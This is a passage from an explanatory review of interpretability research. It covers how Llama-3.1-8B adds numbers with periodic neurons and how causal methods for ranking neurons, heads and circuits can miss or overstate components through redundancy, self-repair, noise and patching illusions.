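In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of questions about months, weekdays and hours, and of sums such as "6+8=". They trained a separate R for each task, variable and position in the network. The clearest change came at the MLP in layer 18 of 32. The table shows the scores just before and after this MLP. In ordinary addition, the start and the offset are the two numbers being added.

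| Task | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs. If the model rotated around the circle of months, a circle for the answer should appear here, but the researchers could not reliably find one at the last token before layers 22 to 25. On its own, this is weak evidence against rotation, because they searched only the top five principal components, and the circle that Engels and colleagues found for the answer in Mistral was also missing from the top components.

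Patching between tasks is more informative. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", regardless of the question. For months, this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. It worked at least 40 percent of the time on each of the three calendar tasks.

They also copied activity from month prompts into addition prompts. Activity from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14, never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt. When the model had answered a month question incorrectly, the copied activity still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, so in those cases the error came after the addition.

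The model's errors fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68 percent when the sum was between 12 and 24 and 31 percent when it was larger. If the model added by rotation, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

Patching alone doesn't rule out that the copied subspace holds 6 and 8 separately and that later layers add them. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a subspace perfectly matched the relation between two words but held the identities of the two words instead. Here, the score for the starting month falls sharply, which makes that explanation less likely.

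The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Patched weekday sums were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Periodic features of the sum

To find out how layer 18 represents the sum, the researchers trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict

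sin(2πs/T) and cos(2πs/T)

where s is the sum and T is a period. Together, the two values give the position of s on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Among all periods up to 150, the clearest short ones were 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but more diffuse signal, from which the researchers chose 50 and 100.

Several circles together identify a number more reliably than one circle does. On the circle with period 100, 14 is only 3.6 degrees from 13 and 15, so a little noise could confuse them. On the circle with period 2, 14 is on the opposite side from both. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, so 14 and 24 are at the same point on it.

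When the researchers patched activity from a month question into an addition prompt, the model sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. The periods explain this error, because all six divide 100 exactly and so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Calendar sums in these tests never reached 100, so the patched activity probably contained no information about the hundreds digit.

A periodic pattern would be weak evidence by itself. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the starting representations of numbers in every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 component than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's representations, while it did no better than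 guessing on the LSTM's. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped. Ranking representations by the strength of their period-10 component would therefore have placed the LSTM above the transformer.

Feucht and colleagues therefore tested the features by intervention. Using probes trained only on addition, they moved the layer-18 activations in calendar questions to the positions for a different sum. On average, the answers shifted to the intended month, weekday or hour. However, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the results varied between prompts. For example, steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the directions determine the answer at their normal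 strength.

### The 28 addition neurons

An MLP neuron affects the residual stream by adding its own fixed direction, d, multiplied by its activation. To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of d lies in the answer subspace:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A neuron scores 1 if its direction lies entirely inside the subspace. A typical score would be about 0.06 for a subspace spanned by 16 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed for addition. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28. Shilov and colleagues report that an attribution score that takes little compute recovered 61 to 93 percent of the 28 neurons, so finding most of them doesn't depend on this particular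 search.

The researchers selected neurons by their output weights alone, with no condition on the shape of their tuning curves. When they plotted average activation against the sum, the curves were periodic. The neurons formed separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron wrote to the circle with the same period. Neurons with short periods therefore have tuning curves with several peaks.

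Each neuron can combine two inputs because it multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. In one neuron with period 5, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. When both conditions hold, the sum of the hour and the offset also leaves a remainder of 1. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use a separate reading for each input like this, while the others mix the inputs. Within each group, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle.

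The next table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers zeroed the 28 neurons and when they zeroed all the other neurons in the same MLP. Calendar offsets cover one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
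| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Removing more than 14,000 other neurons did far less damage than removing these 28, so disturbing the layer doesn't by itself explain the damage. But accuracy without the 28 was still well above guessing, so other parts of the model must also contribute. When only the 28 were kept, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers. The threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

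Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing just these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbors. This is expected because the circle with period 2 separates neighboring numbers best.

### Why a search for peaks can miss a periodic neuron

Wu and colleagues looked for number neurons with straight-line and quadratic fits over the numbers 1 to 40. Suppose a neuron's tuning curve is a perfect wave with period 10:

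a(n) = cos(2π(n − p)/10)

where p is the position of one peak. Over 40 numbers, the wave completes four full cycles and averages zero. Its squared values add up to 20, and the squared deviations of n from its average add up to 5,330. For peaks at 10, 20, 30 and 40, the products of the two add up to 20, so

r = 20 / √(5,330 · 20) = 0.06

Moving the peaks can raise the correlation to at most 0.20 in absolute value (R² = 0.039). Adding a quadratic term raises R² by at most 0.0035, but Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as bell-shaped only if the gain exceeded 0.15. Fitting on the even numbers and testing on the odd ones can't help much either, since no quadratic reaches an R² of 0.05 on either half.

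The same calculation gives very different results for neurons with longer periods.

| Perfect wave over 1 to 40 | R² of a straight line | R² of a quadratic | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10, peaks at 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.004 | 0.007 | Untuned |
| Period 10, peaks at 8, 18, 28, 38 | 0.039 | 0.039 | Untuned |
| Period 50, peak at 20 | 0.006 | 0.974 | Bell-shaped |
| Period 100, peak at 50 | 0.985 | 0.995 | Monotonic |

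A single periodic code could therefore include both the monotonic neurons at the top of a linear ranking and the bell-shaped neurons at the top of a quadratic one. Its neurons with period 10 would rank near the bottom of both. Analysis of variance would detect all four neurons, and testing a wider range of inputs would show that the curves with longer periods repeat.

Wu and colleagues recorded activity at a number in the prompt, while Feucht and colleagues plotted responses to a sum at the last token, so the calculation doesn't show that Wu and colleagues overlooked these particular 28 neurons.

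### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), described arithmetic differently in the closely related Llama3-8B. It ranked MLP neurons by causal effect, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on another arithmetic prompt and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. For each operation, such as addition, keeping the top 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers was enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

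Nikankin and colleagues then compared each neuron's strongest prompts with lists of prompts that fit simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes those results more likely. Other rules concern remainders, patterns of digits, or whether the two numbers are equal. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60 percent of the prompts on the two lists were the same, and 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one rule. They conclude that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each of which raises the probability of some answers, rather than with a general algorithm.

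Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from about 95 percent by an average of 29 points. Accuracy fell less on other prompts, so the rules predict which prompts a group of neurons affects. The figure of 91 percent is less informative, because some rules are easy to match. Half of all numbers are even, so an untuned neuron would agree with the rule "the first number is even" on about half of its prompts.

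The two studies disagree partly about how to label neurons. A neuron with period 10 responds to sums with a certain last digit. Nikankin and colleagues left 10 out of their remainder rules and counted such neurons as digit patterns, so a tally of their remainder neurons would miss the period-10 group. Neurons with periods 2 and 5 fit their remainder rules. A neuron that favors sums ending in 4 follows a simple rule by itself, but it can also be part of a general method for adding.

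Neurons that respond to a single range, such as 150 to 180, are harder to describe as periodic. Some may do a different job in later layers, where the model turns a sum into a particular token. Feucht and colleagues studied neurons in only one layer and selected those that write to the answer subspace. Nikankin and colleagues included any neuron in the 16 layers that had a large effect, then described it with rules they had chosen. They acknowledge that people's ideas about arithmetic shaped those rules.

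### Limits of the account

All the evidence for the 28 neurons comes from one model and from short questions with a fixed wording. In other wordings, zeroing the neurons still lowered accuracy, but the intact model was often much less accurate than on the original questions. When asked in which month a pregnant woman will give birth, it was right only 19 percent of the time. Feucht and colleagues also tested only addition, so the model may answer "What month is four months before July?" in another way. They did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and the model could still use a circle of months in that step.

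The search also needed a hypothesis. Before training, the researchers had to divide each question into a start, an offset and an answer, and predict the result of every swap. They did not have to assume ordinary addition or periodic features, which later patching and probing revealed. But they could divide the questions this way only because they already understood the task. Most text a model reads doesn't come with its variables already identified, and without them, distributed alignment search has no predictions to train on.

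## What causal selection misses

Ranking units by their effect on the output avoids many of the errors of ranking them by activity. But removing an important unit alone can have almost no effect on the output, and changing a direction that the model doesn't normally use can have a large effect.

### Redundant neurons

When Shilov and colleagues removed the six Llama neurons that favor vowels after "an", the median divergence was 4.99. The probability of the model's most likely next word, which averaged 0.57, changed by 0.42 on average.

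To see what each of the six neurons contributes, they took 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests. They removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, then tried all 64 combinations of the six.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
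| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the most effective by itself, but the others can compensate when it is removed. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would see the divergence rise by at most 0.01 and might dismiss all six. Ranking neurons by attribution score still found them, probably because a neuron only had to be among the top five of 14,336 in its layer, which doesn't require a large effect.

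Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Self-repair

Removing one part of a model can also change what later parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another attention layer had a larger effect, which partly compensated for the removal. Researchers call this self-repair.

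Self-repair can hide both units involved. Suppose a unit p equals 1 on every input, a later unit b equals 1 − p, and the output is p + b. Normally b is 0 and the output is 1. Zeroing b alone changes nothing, and zeroing p alone raises b to 1, which keeps the output at 1. Gradient times activation is also zero for each unit, yet zeroing both lowers the output to 0.

In practice, self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every attention head in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of text, by replacing each head's output with its output on a different input. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but replacing their outputs still had a small, noticeable effect. Self-repair therefore tends to lower a head's rank without eliminating its effect.

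In a well-studied case, GPT-2 small can complete the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's margin in favor of the right name was 2.57, and that removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated.

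Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, gradient and ablation effect. No score based on those three measurements in the intact model can then tell them apart. Their own score is the growth in a head's ablation effect once the main heads are gone:

score = (effect with the main heads removed) − (effect with them present)

This score separated the eight backups from the other heads at 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact model reached 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the value fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

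The comparison favors the new score somewhat, because earlier researchers had similarly identified the backups by how they changed after the removal. Gong and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention. When they removed the main heads but held the selected heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply. However, researchers must already know the main heads to use the method.

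Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. In their account, some later units always push against an earlier one, and removing the earlier unit releases the pressure. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons gradually and measured the contribution of 81 later units:

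contribution = c + γλ

λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal, and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. c is the unit's contribution without the signal, and γ is the slope. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 units and was negative in 52 of them. Lines fitted at those three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. This is evidence against units that switch on only after the signal is lost, at least for this task. The high share of negative slopes may not be typical, because the researchers chose units whose output weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

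The two accounts are compatible, since unit b in the example has a constant slope of −1 and is also silent in the intact model. But the difference between silence and opposition matters for a search. A unit that already opposes the answer has a negative effect in the intact model, so researchers can find it if they look for negative effects as well as positive ones. To find a silent unit, they have to remove something else first.

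### Effects too small to measure

Some components have individual effects smaller than the error in measuring them. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 250,000 MLP neurons as it worked through school mathematics problems. Removing a single neuron changed the average loss on the reasoning text by a median of 0.000024, which is below the measurement floor of 0.0001. Mishra estimated that floor from a disturbance about as small as a rounding error.

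Mishra also ranked neurons separately on two halves of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. Mishra therefore calls the importance of single neurons ill-posed at this scale and recommends measuring groups of about 100 or more neurons.

The results are a good reason not to rank all 250,000 neurons individually, but measurements of the few neurons with large effects might still be reliable. If most neurons are irrelevant to a given text, the median effect should be close to zero. The copying neuron in Llama had an effect far above that level.

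Averaging over long texts also hides effects on rare tokens. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.02 on one token in a thousand and does nothing elsewhere, the average rise is 0.00002, well below the floor. Testing only the relevant tokens could detect the effect, much as measuring accuracy on bedrooms showed that the unit for beds mattered.

Individual effects also failed to add up to group effects. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, although the sum of the individual effects was negative in all 50. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but cancellation alone would leave the group's effect equal to the sum. The mismatch must come from interactions between neurons, such as redundancy, or from errors in the small measurements. A shared error of only −0.00002 per neuron would add up to −0.002 over a group, so bias could partly explain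 why all 50 sums were negative. The gradient estimates for neurons were also imprecise, and their rank correlation with real ablations was 0.65.

### Neurons before and after the output projection

The choice of unit can make a mechanism look much larger than it is. An MLP's output projection matrix converts its neuron activations into an update to the residual stream. Many studies that compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features treated the entries of this update as the neurons, rather than the activations themselves.

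Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two choices in Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a behavior. The behavior here was matching a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored every unit, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their averages, and computed

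faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

where m is the model's margin for the right verb form over the wrong one, and "none" means that every unit is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole margin. They also removed the circuit and checked that the margin disappeared.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the update. This is probably because each neuron writes along its own direction, which has 4,096 entries in this model. One active neuron can therefore change thousands of entries, so a circuit made of entries needs many of them to reproduce that neuron's effect. The entries also lack the special status that the nonlinear function gives to single neurons.

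Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the researchers used integrated gradients. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, a form of relevance propagation, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results. RelP computes gradients while treating attention weights, normalization and part of each nonlinear function as constants. It also halves the gradient where the network multiplies two readings of the same input, which corrects the kind of doubling that occurred when the invented network squared 2B + C.

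The estimator can matter even more for whole layers. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimates with real interventions on 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP updates in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. But relevance propagation isn't always best. Eswar and colleagues found that integrated gradients was much better at identifying unnecessary weights in Llama.

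The belief that neurons are a poor basis for circuits therefore rested partly on the wrong units and on noisy estimates. Neurons also avoid a drawback of SAEs, which leave part of the activations unexplained. But a neuron can belong to a small circuit for verbs and do something unrelated in other text, so the result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. A small circuit is also easier to find for four simple sentence patterns than for most of what a language model does. Arora and colleagues found similar results in two Gemma-2 models, but they used the same sentences.

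They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example, 257 neurons scored highly. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Some single neurons can thus have a clear role, but we can't infer how many do from groups picked by hand.

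### The subspace-patching illusion

Causal tests, including the patching in distributed alignment search, can also produce false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching activations along a learned direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 on prompt P and −1 on prompt Q, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but the output would change if it took another value. Copying either unit's value from P to Q has no effect on the output, because the first unit is unused and the second is already 0 on Q.

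Now copy along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The coordinates of P and Q along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds their difference, √2, times v:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch sets the second unit to 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. This happens because the first unit differs between the prompts and the second affects the output. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal carries the information the model uses, although the patch created a new route to the output.

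Makelov and colleagues found a likely case in GPT-2 small, using sentences about pairs of names. They learned a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name came first, though earlier work had found no important role for this MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's margin for the right name. At a 100 percent reduction, the model would on average favor neither name.

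| Activity copied | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The part that can't | 0% |

Copying all of the MLP's activity slightly helped the model, while copying one direction within it removed nearly half the margin. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected from everything later in the model. Such layers therefore have many disconnected directions that can combine with a dormant one. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7 percent, and by 127.5 percent after the researchers removed its disconnected part.

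In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies in directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation can have a disconnected part too. They illustrate this with a three-unit network from Makelov et al.'s paper. For an input x, its units are x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, but they calculate that removing its disconnected part leaves only 20 percent of its effect.

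That calculation doesn't rescale the remaining part of the direction to length 1. If we rescale it, as Makelov and colleagues do, the third unit keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading diagonal between the first two units, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. We therefore can't use this small network to check whether the test works. In GPT-2, where many directions can affect the output, the test did separate the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

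The reply also points out that copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, and interprets this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that removes half the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

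The remaining disagreement is about whether such a direction reveals real structure. A layer could contain two signals that normally cancel, and a patch that changes only one of them would reveal the other. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Either way, a successful patch along a learned direction is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Useful further tests are to copy the whole layer and to check whether the patched activity ever occurs naturally. The evidence for Llama's addition mechanism is stronger than a single patch would provide, because removing 28 neurons also disrupted the answers.

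### Circuits that matter to every task

A circuit can be necessary for a task because it is necessary for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with five models and six tasks, including addition, logic, the name sentences and general knowledge questions. For each task, they selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of units on each of 1,000 prompts, then defined the circuit as the units selected on at least half the prompts.

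They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. The last column of the table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy a task lost when they zeroed its own circuit than when they zeroed another task's circuit. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's selected units that also belong to the task's circuit.

| Units | Score | Reuse | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
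| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so tasks that use different neurons can still need the same MLP.

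Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. Circuit size may explain part of this. Each circuit contained ten percent of the neurons, or at least 22,900 per prompt, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for verb agreement. If most of the selected neurons have effects too small to rank reliably, their order will change from prompt to prompt even if a small core stays the same. Reuse was also low when Li and Subramani selected only 1 percent, which is still more than 2,000 neurons.

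SAE features did not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, their circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The choice of score also affected which units were included in a circuit. For heads and MLPs, the circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined units, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 percent. Which components are listed as important may therefore depend more on the score than on the task.

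### Prompts, outputs and replacement values

Every causal score compares the model with an altered version of itself, so it depends on how researchers alter the unit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. Replacing it with 2, the midpoint, removes the difference between them. Ahmad and colleagues express the strength of the signal after any replacement v as

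λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activation on the current statement, a′ is its activation on the matching one, and m is their midpoint. On the true statement, zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. On the false statement, zeroing gives λ = 2, which doubles the correct signal. Zeroing could therefore harm one answer and help the other, and an average over both would understate the neuron's importance. Replacing the neuron with its average over a balanced set of statements comes closer to the midpoint, but not for every pair.

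The choice of which output to measure matters just as much. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it into the final answer. In the four models that Mishra tested, the loss on answer tokens was at most 0.004, so there was little loss that removing a head could change. Mishra ranked the attention heads of two smaller models by their effect on these tokens and removed the lowest-ranked 12 or 13 percent. Accuracy was 28 and 32 points lower than when the ranking used the reasoning tokens. Results for two larger models were too variable to show which ranking was better.

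The choice of prompts determines which parts of a mechanism can receive a score. In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues multiplied each gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on a singular and a plural subject. A neuron that is equally active on "The parent" and "The parents" scores zero, even if the model needs it to produce any verb. This helps isolate grammatical number but leaves out the rest of the computation. Results can also differ among prompts that all end in "an". Removing the six vowel neurons had little effect after common phrases such as "to give you an", where the model could still predict "example".
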